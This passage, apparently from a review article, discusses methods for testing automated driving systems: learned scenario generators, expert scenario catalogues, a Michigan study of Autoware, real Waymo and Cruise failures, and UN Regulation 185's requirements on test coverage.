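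Adjusting the planner with these scenarios reduced its crash rate on difficult scenes from 68.6% to 51.4% but raised it on ordinary scenes from 4.6% to 6.0%. The researchers avoided the increase on ordinary scenes by giving the planner a separate set of parameters for dangerous situations, which left the crash rate on difficult scenes at 54.3%.

### Sampling many failures in proportion

A search for the single most probable failure says little about the rest. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, instead try to sample all the failures in proportion to how often they occur. Their target is the product from the table above:

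p(x | crash) ∝ P(crash | x) × p(x).

Here x is a sequence of sensor errors, not a traffic scene. An automated car crosses an intersection with one other vehicle and observes that vehicle's position and speed 23 times. Each observation has four random errors.

Training requires no crash data. The diffusion model generates sequences of errors, the simulator plays them out, and the model trains on the 10% that came closest to a collision. After several rounds, most of the training is on crashes and near misses. To check the result, Wang and colleagues ran plain simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks, including 707 million for the case where both the automated car and the other vehicle come from the south. They also compared their model with the cross-entropy method, which fits a single bell curve to the failures. In the table, coverage is roughly the share of failures from the plain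 simulations that resemble one from the model.

| Other vehicle comes from | Crash rate, plain simulation | Crash rate, diffusion | Crash rate, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21.3% | 0% | 80% | none |
| East | 0.00925% | 1.60% | 1.38% | 78% | 38% |
| West | 0.00217% | 0.94% | 0.69% | 43% | 24% |
| North | 0.0757% | 0.48% | 1.30% | 90% | 48% |

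The diffusion model produced crashes about 147,000 times as often as plain simulation in the southern case, but only six times as often in the northern one. In the northern case, the cross-entropy method produced more crashes than the diffusion model but about half as many kinds of crash, so ranking the two methods by number of crashes alone would have put the worse sampler first.

The western result should worry a tester most, because more than half of the failures there had no close match among the model's samples, and only the plain simulations revealed this. A maker whose ADS crashes far less often could not run enough plain simulations to check for such gaps. The researchers chose the level of sensor noise to produce a reasonable number of crashes, so the rates do not describe a real car. A tester who wants a failure rate from such samples still needs importance weights.

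Choosing scenes by their risk can produce more dangerous ones, even without any measure of how likely they are. In *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) varied weather, traffic density, road sections and camera faults in a simulator, and used the measured risk of earlier scenes to choose later ones. With their two methods, 83% and 92% of scenes were high-risk, compared with 56% to 71% for three methods that ignored earlier results. The improvement is modest because the conditions were already hostile enough to make more than half of the scenes high-risk without any guidance.

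### Asking for a percentile of danger

These searches can push every scene to an extreme. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How corner is a corner case?*, let the tester choose how far to go. They use post-encroachment time as the measure of danger and rank each outcome among the plausible futures of the same traffic situation. The tester requests a percentile p, and the program looks up the corresponding target:

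target = the value that a share 1 − p of natural futures fall below.

When p = 0.9, a tenth of the natural futures are more dangerous than the target. The target depends on the situation. In German motorway recordings, the smallest post-encroachment time was one second or less in 32% of cases with three to five vehicles and 61% of cases with nine or more.

A neural network estimates this distribution from about one second of recorded movement. A diffusion model then generates the next seven seconds, and the program nudges the vehicles towards the target during the last steps of sampling. Liu and colleagues made 1,440 requests, using 96 starting situations, five percentiles and three random draws. The generated future was within 0.05 of the requested percentile in 1,422 cases, or 98.75%. When the diffusion model received the request without the nudging, the share was 24.8%. The method worked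 about as well with time to collision in car-following scenes.

This control is impressive, but it was shown only for ordinary levels of danger. The highest percentile requested was 0.9, and one in ten natural futures is at least that dangerous. A one-in-a-million future would require p = 0.999999, and the training set had only 9,913 clips from which to estimate that level of danger. All the recordings came from motorways, and the program measured its success with the same estimated distribution that supplied the targets.

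Even when a generator produces the scenes requested, an ADS must be tested in them to show whether it fails. Liu and colleagues replaced one car with a rule-based planner and replayed the generated paths of the others. The planner had a collision in 14.6% of scenarios at p = 0.9, compared with 1.4% at p = 0.7 and 1.0% with the recorded traffic. In every collision in the generated scenarios, a replayed vehicle that could not react to the planner hit it from behind, so the researchers treat the collisions as a measure of pressure from behind. Hard braking is a better sign that the scenes were harder for the planner. It braked hard in 12.9% of scenarios at p = 0.9, compared with 3.1% with the recorded traffic.

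### Learning from real crashes

Generators can also learn what is dangerous from crash records. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, train a variational autoencoder only on human crash data. The autoencoder describes two vehicles by seven numbers, such as their relative position, heading and speed. The program then adjusts a model of normal driving until a chosen car enters one of the risky states. A point's position in the autoencoder's latent space therefore corresponds to a kind of danger, whereas points at the edge of an ordinary latent space are only rare.

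*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces CrashSim, which uses individual crashes as templates. A vision-language model is given a recorded scene and picks a vehicle that might cause a crash. CrashSim finds a similar crash among reconstructions from SHRP2, the American study of ordinary drivers, and adapts its movements and timing to the recorded scene. A diffusion model then generates the traffic, guided by this template.

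In real crashes, drivers usually brake before impact, but Peng and colleagues found that the attacking cars in STRIVE, one of the earlier searches, mostly kept accelerating. CrashSim addresses this weakness. Emergency reactions took up 32% of the crash sequence in real cases and 22% in CrashSim's, but 12% without the crash templates. CrashSim's mix of crash types was also close to reality, with a total variation distance of 0.093 across five broad categories. As with NeuralNDE's crash rate, some of this agreement is built in, because the guidance rewards realistic timing and the model that picks the vehicle receives real crash statistics.

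Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to create more than 4,000 crashes and near misses and tested five planners on them. The gap between the best and worst planners' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.08 in ordinary recorded traffic and 0.58 in these scenes. A planner that had learned by imitation reacted late or not at all when the car ahead slowed down, while one that followed lane rules made unstable evasive manoeuvres. Knowing how a planner fails is more useful to a maker choosing what to fix than a list of improbable scenes. But CrashSim's templates come from human crashes, and records of human drivers are unlikely to contain failures such as braking for a shadow or not recognising a construction closure.

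### Is low likelihood worth anything by itself?

Almost the only evidence that low likelihood alone finds failures is SceneGen's traffic violation. The methods shown to produce crashes all target dangerous scenes directly, and most use likelihood only to keep the scenes plausible. I would therefore not expect a manufacturer to find many defects by testing the least likely scenes.

In a simple and fair experiment, a tester could draw 2,000 scenes at random from a generator and another 2,000 from its least likely 1%, remove the physically impossible ones, and run the same ADS in the rest. The tester should count only crashes that a reference driver would have avoided. If nearly all the scenes remained and the ADS had 20 such crashes in the random group and 40 in the unlikely one, the difference would be about 2.6 standard errors. An ADS good enough for public roads would crash much less often,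 so the experiment would need far more scenes or would have to count milder failures, such as hard braking.

Low likelihood is more useful for checking recorded scenes, because they really happened. When a recording gets a very low likelihood, the generator models something in it badly. Developers can check the recording for sensor errors, add it to the tests if it is genuine, and look for similar recordings before relying on the generator in that kind of traffic.

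## Does each approach find failures that the other misses?

The most direct way to find out is to give one ADS both kinds of test. A University of Michigan group that includes developers of NeuralNDE published such a study in October 2026. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has two parts. Part I describes the method and Part II reports the results.

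The ADS was Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the open-source system Autoware. The group designed the tests without using knowledge of Autoware's software. The ODD was American city streets with a 30 mph limit, during the day in sunny or cloudy weather.

### Fourteen catalogue entries

The catalogue had 14 entries, each for one skill, such as responding to a cut-in or turning left across oncoming traffic. The types of crash these entries represent made up 63.3% of all crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. Most entries had two parameters. For a cut-in, these were the gap and the difference in speed when the other car started to move over.

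The researchers graded most cases by required deceleration and took the boundaries between grades from recorded human driving. They used 11,701 examples for cut-ins.

| Risk level of a cut-in | Required deceleration | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | up to 0.27 m/s² | No |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 m/s² | Yes |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 m/s² | Yes |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 m/s² | Yes, most densely |
| Infeasible | above 7.06 m/s² | No |

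Human drivers braked harder than 1.96 m/s² in about 10% of the recorded cut-ins and harder than 4.41 m/s² in about 1%. By the simple formula for required deceleration, an ADS closing on the other car at 3 m/s faces low risk with a gap of 3 metres, medium risk with 2 metres and high risk with 1 metre. With a gap of 0.6 metres, the case is infeasible and is left out.

Autoware drove each of the 783 cases three times in simulation, and a single collision in any case failed the whole entry it belonged to. Autoware failed eight of the 14 entries. The six it passed were cut-ins, following another car, a car drifting over from the next lane, a pedestrian at a crosswalk, a stopped car partly blocking the lane, and a traffic light turning yellow.

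| Failed entry | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% |
| Oncoming car drifting into the lane | 51 | 71.2% |
| Car turning left across the ADS's path | 99 | 55.6% |
| Car merging into a roundabout ahead of the ADS | 74 | 45.9% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32.4% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Car turning right in front of the ADS | 72 | 2.8% |
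| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% |

Many of these collisions happened in easy cases. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, Autoware hit the pedestrian in 21 of the 27 low-risk runs, which required braking at less than 2 m/s². When a car turned left across its path, Autoware crashed in 39 of 96 low-risk runs. When an oncoming car drifted into its lane, Autoware did not steer aside in any of 153 runs.

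The group also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving on two of these entries on a real track, using a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms. The Tesla passed all ten cases. This suggests that a car can handle the cases that Autoware failed, but it is weak evidence about the Tesla itself, because ten passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

### How far does one pass reach?

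Liu and colleagues want a pass in every tested case to support a claim about the cases in between. They assume that an ADS that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and that this holds over a shorter distance when the case is harder. If c stands for a case's parameters and δ(c) for its risk, a pass is taken to vouch for all cases within a radius of

γ(c) = 1 / δ(c).

The confidence that the ADS has the skill is then

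1 − average probability of failure at c, given all the passes,

where the average gives each case a weight proportional to γ(c), so easy cases count for more. The researchers add test cases until the confidence would reach 95% if the ADS passed them all.

The probability of failure in this formula is an assumption. The cut-in example sets it to zero near every passed case. That leaves doubt only about cases that are not close to any tested one, so the 95% measures how densely the tests fill the range. The formula as printed averages only over the neighbourhoods of passed cases, so setting the probability to zero there would give 100% confidence after a single pass. The formula makes sense only if the average runs over the whole range of feasible cases.

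Autoware's results count against the assumption. In the entry where a car turns right in front of the ADS, one case ended in a collision in one of its three runs. Autoware did not brake in that run, which began with a time to collision of 1.25 seconds. In the other two runs, which began at 1.26 and 1.28 seconds, it braked and avoided the other car. Passing a case once therefore did not guarantee passing even a repeat of it. If a case fails in a third of all runs, all three runs will miss the failure about 30% of the time.

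Good performance on one entry did not carry over to similar entries either. Autoware approached pedestrians at 5 m/s both at crosswalks and elsewhere. At crosswalks, it had no collisions in 150 runs and began braking 0.6 to 1.5 seconds after the pedestrian started moving. Elsewhere, it had 78 collisions in 99 runs and began braking after 1.0 to 3.1 seconds, usually too gently. A catalogue with only the crosswalk entry would have missed these collisions.

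### About 3,500 laps in simulated traffic

In the other test, Autoware drove laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track. The track has an urban main road, six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Each lap began with different traffic and ended early if Autoware crashed. The researchers used importance sampling to make dangerous moves by other cars more common.

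Liu and colleagues simulated the other cars with a model of driver behaviour fitted to recorded driving, not with a deep network that generates whole scenes. The simulated drivers crash too rarely, so the researchers added human errors. At every time step, each driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. This can lead to a dangerous cut-in, a car running a red light or a conflict in a roundabout.

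The researchers then tuned how often each kind of error occurs. Their model of the crash rate is

simulated rate of crash type k = Σ Aₖᵢ × Iᵢ over all errors i,

where Aₖᵢ is the rate of type-k crashes that error i causes at first, and Iᵢ is a factor between 0.5 and 2 that makes the error rarer or more common. A program picks the factors that bring the simulated rates as close as possible to the recorded ones. The researchers run the simulation again with the new frequencies and repeat the process, because crashes are only roughly proportional to errors.

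As a simplified example, suppose overlooking the car ahead causes 1.0 rear-end crashes per million miles, while overlooking cross traffic causes 0.2 rear-end crashes and 0.8 side impacts. Police records show 1.6 rear-end crashes and 0.4 side impacts. Halving the second error gives the right number of side impacts but only 0.1 rear-end crashes. The first error has to account for the other 1.5, so it must become 1.5 times as common.

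Liu and colleagues tuned their simulated human drivers to crash statistics, as NeuralNDE's developers did. The tuned drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This agreement mainly shows that the tuning worked, though Liu and colleagues say it confirms the simulation's fidelity.

### What the crash rate means

Autoware crashed an estimated 3.01 times per thousand miles, or once every 330 miles. This is about 1,000 times the human rate.

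The exact figure deserves little confidence. The researchers bypassed perception by giving Autoware the true position of every object, so the estimate leaves out crashes that begin with a missed or misidentified object. The published description of the traffic mentions only vehicles, although pedestrians caused Autoware's worst result in the catalogue. Both omissions would tend to make the estimate too low. But the simulated drivers may make more dangerous moves than real ones, which would make it too high. As with NeuralNDE, matching the human crash rate does not rule this out.

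The human crash rate is also an average for Michigan, and people probably crash more often per mile on a route made up largely of intersections and roundabouts. If they crashed at ten times the state average on such a route, Autoware's crash rate would still be about 100 times theirs.

I therefore think the conclusion that Autoware was far from ready for public roads is sound. To reverse it, the traffic model would have to overestimate the danger to Autoware by a factor of about 1,000 while still giving the right number of human crashes. The catalogue results also agree with it. But if an ADS is about as safe as a human driver, an error of a factor of two in the traffic model would decide whether it looks better or worse than one.

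The group repeated some laps on the real track with a Lincoln running Autoware among virtual cars, again without using its perception. The Lincoln crashed in various ways there too. Once, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it. Simulated steering and brakes therefore do not fully explain the failures.

### Three failures credited to generated traffic

Liu and colleagues present three faults as examples of what continuous traffic can reveal and separate scenarios may miss.

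In a small roundabout, Autoware tried to replan its path when an entering car slightly intruded on its lane. The replanning caused an error, and Autoware stopped and did not start again. The fault appeared only when the two cars were in particular relative positions. It was new to the researchers, and Autoware's developers fixed it after the researchers reported it. This is good evidence that generated traffic can find real faults.

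The catalogue had an entry for cars merging into a roundabout, with 74 cases, but an ADS passed the entry if it never collided. A car that stopped for no reason would have passed, so the catalogue could have missed the freeze even if one of the cases had triggered it. Engineers had little reason to write an entry for the freeze before the laps, but they can now add one with finely spaced positions for the entering car and a rule that the ADS must leave the roundabout.

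The second fault was that Autoware did not yield to aggressive drivers entering a roundabout when Autoware had the right of way. It responded only once the other car was in its path, which caused several crashes. The catalogue tests also exposed this problem. Autoware collided in 102 of the 222 runs of the catalogue's roundabout scenario, and in 96 of those collisions it braked at an average of 0.5 m/s² or less. For this fault, the generated traffic mostly added evidence that the problem also arises during a normal drive.

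The third fault occurred at an intersection where Autoware had a green light to turn left. It stopped in the middle and blocked traffic because it predicted that a car on the crossing road would run a red light. The part of Autoware that predicts other cars' movements did not take traffic lights into account. The developers had already listed this limitation in the manual.

Rediscovering a documented fault without using the documentation is a useful check that a test can find real defects. This catalogue had missed the fault. Autoware passed the traffic-light entry in every run, but that entry contained only the ADS and a light turning yellow, and the fault occurs only when a second car is also present.

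The catalogue tests in turn found collisions with pedestrians away from crosswalks, which were not reported from the laps. The crashes that the researchers describe from the laps are all between vehicles, apparently because the traffic had no pedestrians. The catalogue missed failures that the laps found because it had few interactions and its pass mark counted only collisions.

The study does not show which method finds more failures for the same effort. The catalogue took 2,349 short runs, while the laps took about 936 hours on cloud computers. Autoware is also so weak that almost any reasonable test would find failures. A comparison on an ADS that passed all 14 entries would give much better evidence of whether generated traffic finds failures that a good catalogue misses.

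### Scenes that engineers edited by hand

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, tested planners on interPlan, a set of 80 scenes they made by editing nuPlan recordings by hand. In some scenes they added parked cars, construction zones, crashed vehicles or pedestrians who step out as the ADS approaches. In others they moved the destination so that the planner had to change lanes.

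PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that had won the nuPlan challenge, scored 92 out of 100 on ordinary recorded scenes but 42 on interPlan. DTPP, which tied for the best interPlan score among the learned planners, fell from 73 to 25. These scores combine safety with comfort and progress, so they are not failure rates. A planner gets zero for causing a crash or getting stuck behind an obstacle. PDM-Closed scored zero at accident sites. It also never reached the correct lane in the lane-change scenes, because its designers had not built it to change lanes. The ordinary scenes had not revealed this because a planner could get an almost perfect score on them by staying in its lane.

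Hallgarten and colleagues also looked for hard scenes without editing any. They ran PDM-Closed on a standard set of recorded scenes and examined the 51 in which it scored below 60.

| What was behind the low score | Scenes |
|---|---|
| The simulation started in an unsafe position | 13 |
| An object suddenly appeared | 7 |
| Simulated cars behaved unrealistically, for instance by running a red light | 8 |
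| The planner made a basic mistake, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |
| A pedestrian followed the recording and could not react | 6 |
| A merging car could not react | 4 |

More than half of these low scores came from faults in the simulation, and none of the scenes required a lane change in traffic. If the researchers had only counted the scenes, they would have thought they had 51 hard tests. The result also shows the value of having people write scenarios, since they can ask for situations that the recordings do not contain.

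Later planners still score lower on InterPlan scenes than on recorded ones. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on a set called InterPlan10, which is probably the original 80 scenes, judging by PDM-Closed's score of 41.8. The best planner in the paper's comparison scores 45.9 on this set and about 91 on a random selection of recorded scenes. If InterPlan10 is the original set, that planner is still behind one from 2024 that scored 53, in which a language model chose the manoeuvre and PDM-Closed carried it out.

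The same paper tests a learned alternative to editing by hand. Nie and colleagues trained a token-based traffic model to make one or two cars in a scene obstruct the planner. This lowered the scores of all seven planners tested, but the average fell only from 70.2 to 67.5. Most of the loss came from slower progress and shorter times to collision. Two of the planners had slightly better collision scores with the obstructing cars.

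The two methods changed different things, so this does not prove that people are better than models at finding failures. Hallgarten and colleagues could put traffic cones across a lane or give the planner a new destination. The learned model could only change how the cars already in the scene moved, and the researchers limited it to fairly realistic movements. If a planner cannot get past a construction zone, tests without one will not reveal that failure, however much traffic they include.

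### Scenes that follow a written specification

In a third design, people control the danger and a model generates the rest of the scene. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, write each scenario in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold at certain times. For a cut-in, the specification requires another car to come within half a metre of the centre of the tested car's lane at some point between one and four seconds. The car must stay there for 0.8 seconds, with a gap of 1 to 15 metres. A language model can draft the specification from a plain-language description, and a program checks the draft for errors.

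A second program then changes an existing scene as little as possible to meet the specification. It first moves the attacking car while the tested car continues without reacting. It then computes how the tested car could respond, with the response starting only after the attack has become visible and a reaction time of 0.6 seconds has passed. This is stricter than STRIVE's check, in which the safe path could begin before the danger was foreseeable.

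Two learned planners were tested on 100 edited scenes from each of two data sources, and on the same scenes before editing. A planner failed if it caused a collision or left the road.

| Data source and planner | Failures in original scenes | Failures in edited scenes |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, Diffusion Planner | 0% | 6% |
| nuScenes, Flow Planner | 2% | 17% |
| CommonRoad, Diffusion Planner | 3% | 13% |
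| CommonRoad, Flow Planner | 4% | 18% |

Before rounding, the increases were between 5 and 15 percentage points, and almost all the additional failures were collisions with the attacking car. The planners hardly ever failed in the original nuScenes scenes, which were samples from a diffusion model of traffic, but a small, deliberate change to those samples exposed more failures. This is good evidence that people's knowledge of dangerous manoeuvres can make a learned generator a better source of tests.

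The edited scenes were not unreasonably hard. In all 284 valid cut-in and braking scenes in the paper's main set, the car could avoid a collision by braking in its lane at 2 m/s² or less, even if it kept to its original plan until the reaction time had passed. Changing one number in the specification could make the scenes harder. In 64 nuScenes scenes where the car ahead brakes, this raised Flow Planner's failure rate from 13% to 42%. A failure rate from such scenes therefore depends on how hard the tester makes them, and does not estimate a crash rate on the road.

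The method still needs both a list of scenario types and suitable recordings. NHTSA's pre-crash typology has 37 types. Zeng and colleagues found that public driving data had the necessary road users and maps for 16 of them, and produced at least one valid scene for 11. Those 11 types account for 46.9% of American crashes, though four of them each rest on a single successful attempt. Two other types depend on the state of traffic lights, which the data do not record, and others need a reversing or parked car to cause the danger. The generator had no scenes in which to build these scenarios, although an engineer can describe them in a sentence.

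### Do most crashes happen in ordinary conditions?

Testers may not need to search so hard for strange scenes if most failures happen in ordinary driving. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which found that over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that testing should cover basic skills as well as extreme cases. Autoware's many collisions in low-risk cases support this conclusion.

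But the finding does not show that unusual conditions are safe. If they make up 1% of the miles and 10% of the crashes, their crash rate per mile is 11 times that of ordinary conditions. A maker that wants fewer crashes overall has good reason to start with ordinary driving, but one looking for weaknesses should also test unusual conditions. The percentage also doesn't reflect severity, since minor and fatal crashes count equally.

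A rare arrangement of cars can occur in ordinary conditions. Autoware froze on a simulated clear day when a car entered a roundabout slightly too far over. A crash report would probably record nothing unusual about the road or the weather. The 90% figure is therefore a good reason to include basic skills in a catalogue, but it does little to show that generating many variations of ordinary traffic is unnecessary.

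### What would have exposed the failures on real roads?

Some of the most serious recent failures on public roads were not crashes, so the 90% figure does not apply to them. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. A catalogue entry could expose this failure if it included the bus, its lights and its folding stop sign, and required the ADS to stay stopped. A rule that the ADS must not hit anyone would not be enough, because an ADS can pass a stopped bus illegally without hitting a child.

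A traffic model that represents a road user only by its type, size, position and speed could not expose the school bus failure, because it would represent a bus letting children off as a large parked vehicle. The collision avoidance tests that Waymo published in 2022 were not meant for this problem either, since they cover urgent conflicts that another road user starts. Waymo has other tests, and we cannot tell from the recall alone whether it had no test for school buses or had one that the software passed.

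Waymo's cars entered freeway construction closures in November 2026. To test for this, a catalogue entry would need to include the cones, barriers and signs in the many layouts that road crews use, and count entering the closure as a failure. Hallgarten and colleagues had already included construction zones in their tests in 2024, so testers could have thought of such an entry. However, an ADS that passes in ten layouts may still fail to recognise an eleventh.

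The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 is a harder case for both approaches. Many traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's cars stopped and blocked the road. Waymo said its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. During the power cut, so many cars asked at once that the answers were delayed. Waymo also said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day.

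An ADS could therefore have passed a catalogue test with one car and one dark traffic light, and also a simulation of a single ADS in very realistic traffic. To find the failure, a test would have had to include the whole fleet and the remote staff. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and the power cut produces 150 a minute. The queue then grows by 50 a minute, and after 20 minutes a car that asks for help waits 10 minutes for an answer. This queue can't be detected from the scene around the car or from how likely that scene is.

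Both tests in the Michigan study miss failures that happen after a crash, because a catalogue run and a lap in simulated traffic each end at the first collision. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged the person about 20 feet. Either test could have recorded the impact, but neither would have run long enough to show what the car did next.

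## What do regulators accept as evidence?

Regulators do not expect tests to catch every failure before approval. The rules that the UN's vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026 also require evidence about how the maker manages safety and how its vehicles perform once they are in use. In March, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that they rely more on this evidence and on the safety case than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). (UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, hosts the forum.)

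The forum adopted two texts with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 is mainly for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale and accepts the other countries' approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records twelve votes for the GTR and three abstentions. China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all voted for it.

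UN Regulation 185 and the global technical regulation (GTR) both require the manufacturer to have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility and controlling changes throughout the life of the automated driving system (ADS). The manufacturer also submits a safety case for the particular ADS, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a type approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, and a designated assessor may do so under the GTR.

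After approval, the maker must monitor its vehicles and report on their performance. Regulators are also interested in near misses as an early warning. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a European Commission paper from October 2026 that tested this idea on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the American SHRP2 recordings. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect metric scores 1, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Cheng and colleagues found a score of only 0.684 for time to collision, but on the harder task of distinguishing crashes from conflicts that ended safely.

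Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, later than UN News suggested in June when it reported that the new rules would take effect in about a month. The global technical regulation (GTR) has been on the UN's register since 24 June, but it binds manufacturers only in countries that adopt it into national law.

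### Scenarios and coverage in Regulation 185

Foretellix, which sells software for measuring test coverage, quotes the main provisions of R185 in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. These provisions distinguish three kinds of situation. A nominal situation is normal driving, a critical one requires prompt action to avoid a crash or reduce its severity, and a failure situation involves a fault in the ADS, such as a broken sensor. Elsewhere in this subject, "failure" usually means a forbidden outcome, such as a collision, rather than a fault.

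| Subject | What the maker must provide | What the assessor must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Generating scenarios | A description of how it identifies and generates nominal, critical and failure situations | Whether these are the appropriate situations |
| Selecting scenarios | An explanation of how the selection covers reasonably foreseeable situations, including ones where the ADS must start a fallback response, such as pulling over | What is reasonably foreseeable, and whether the maker explored the parameters well enough |
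| Covering the ODD | The "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage" | Whether the coverage is reasonable, including at the edges of the ODD |
| Combining tests | Results from simulation, track and road | Whether their combined coverage is enough to support the safety case |

The maker must therefore have a coverage metric and a target, but none of the quoted provisions specifies either. A maker could choose a metric that makes its tests look good, as in the earlier example of two test sets, and the assessor would have to notice what the tests leave out. Foretellix calls reasonable coverage a pass/fail criterion. An authority can reject a safety case that lacks reasonable coverage, but there is no fixed threshold.

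The regulation requires real-world testing as one of three sources of evidence, so Foretellix goes too far in writing that miles driven are not evidence under it. A count of miles is weak evidence of coverage, but a record of what happened during those miles can show which situations the ADS encountered and how often.

An annex to the regulation allows manufacturers to measure coverage of both the test scenarios and the skills the ADS showed in them. Good coverage of the scenarios would not reveal a fault like Autoware's freeze in the roundabout unless someone also checked whether the ADS drove on.

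Combining results from different kinds of test is reasonable because no single kind can do everything. Suppose a manufacturer simulates 10,000 variations of a cut-in and repeats 20 of them on a track. The track results can show whether the simulator predicts the braking correctly, and road recordings can show which variations are common. But the other 9,980 have only been simulated, so counting them as covered depends on trusting the simulator for variations that the manufacturer hasn't checked on the track.

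The rules also contain some catalogue-like lists. In May 2026, experts discussed a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of "other road user". Some asked whether an ADS would have to respond to insects. The experts noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. A generator like SceneGen, which produces only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, could not supply tests for these animal behaviours.

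None of the provisions that Foretellix quotes mention learned generators. Foretellix says the maker's approach should draw on data-driven, knowledge-driven and stochastic methods. A catalogue written by experts is knowledge-driven, and sampling from a learned generator is both data-driven and stochastic, so both fit that approach. A maker may use a learned generator, but would still have to justify the scenes it selects.

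### The unfinished guidance

Words such as "reasonable" and "sufficient" leave a lot to interpretation, so the UN is preparing a guidance document to help authorities apply them consistently. The guidance explains the requirements without adding new ones, according to the May draft described in UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

The most relevant proposal on coverage is the European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (30 April 2026). It would have assessors consider the operational environment, the skills of the ADS, the types of scenario, compliance with the rules of the road, and how these four depend on one another. Under a proposed footnote, no single item can robustly document coverage. Testing every type of scenario would therefore not be enough, because a maker might have tested each type only in dry weather.

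On the same day, the European Commission proposed guidance on selecting scenarios. It encourages makers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the total number, which depends on the ODD and the intended use. The revision removed references to user numbers and statistical methods for assessing sample size. A maker could still use the rule of three to justify its number of tests, but the guidance would not direct it to a specific calculation.

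The assessor can also order tests to confirm the maker's claims. Another proposal from the European Commission's *ADS* (2026) would let the assessor choose scenarios based on the ADS, its ODD and the safety case. These tests could be virtual if they fall within the simulation toolchain's scope, and could take place inside, at the edge of or outside the ODD. A further proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let the assessor point out scenarios missing from the maker's evidence and ask for more tests.

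If a scenario catalogue has no entry for a stopped school bus, an assessor can easily ask for one and specify the bus's lights. With a generator, the maker needs a way to produce the requested scene, which is impossible if the model has no variable for the lights.

The guidance is also meant to clarify which human driver the ADS must be compared with. A July proposal treats the "competent and careful" driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it. UN Regulation 157, by contrast, offers two detailed driver models. If the reference driver reacts half a second later, more collisions count as unpreventable, so assessors will need to examine the choice of driver as carefully as the test results.

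In September 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles reviewed the revised guidance and asked for it to go to the vehicle forum for consideration in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists it among the papers for the forum's 16 to 20 November session. If this timetable holds, Regulation 185 will take effect about two months before its guidance is final.

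In a paper from 30 September, the United Kingdom found that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. It also asked whether the assessment section, which contains several of the coverage provisions above, should stay as it is or be aligned, simplified, merged into other sections or removed.

A second phase of work is due to produce draft amendments by January 2029. It may address cases like the San Francisco power cut, since the United Kingdom has suggested considering requirements for how an ADS performs when expected remote support does not arrive. Japan wants the group to look at end-to-end driving systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. That work does not concern the AI that generates traffic for testing these systems.

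### The European Union's own regulation

EU Regulation 2022/1426, in place since 2022, requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to show that the automated driving system (ADS) is free of unreasonable safety risks "in the relevant scenarios and during the ADS lifetime". The version consolidated on 24 March 2026 includes an amendment that, among other changes, reworded the definitions of the driving functions the ADS performs.

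The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives a more specific list of tests than the UN provisions quoted above. Its test section assigns seven groups of scenarios to the track, including lane keeping, lane changes, cut-ins and cut-outs, and three to the road, including responses to road layouts and national traffic rules.

DGITM, the French transport directorate, considers the lists insufficient because their scenarios mostly involve the ADS and one other road user, whose action could lead to a collision. It suggests adding vehicles that hide the other road user or block the ADS's planned manoeuvre. For example, a parked van could hide a child crossing the road.

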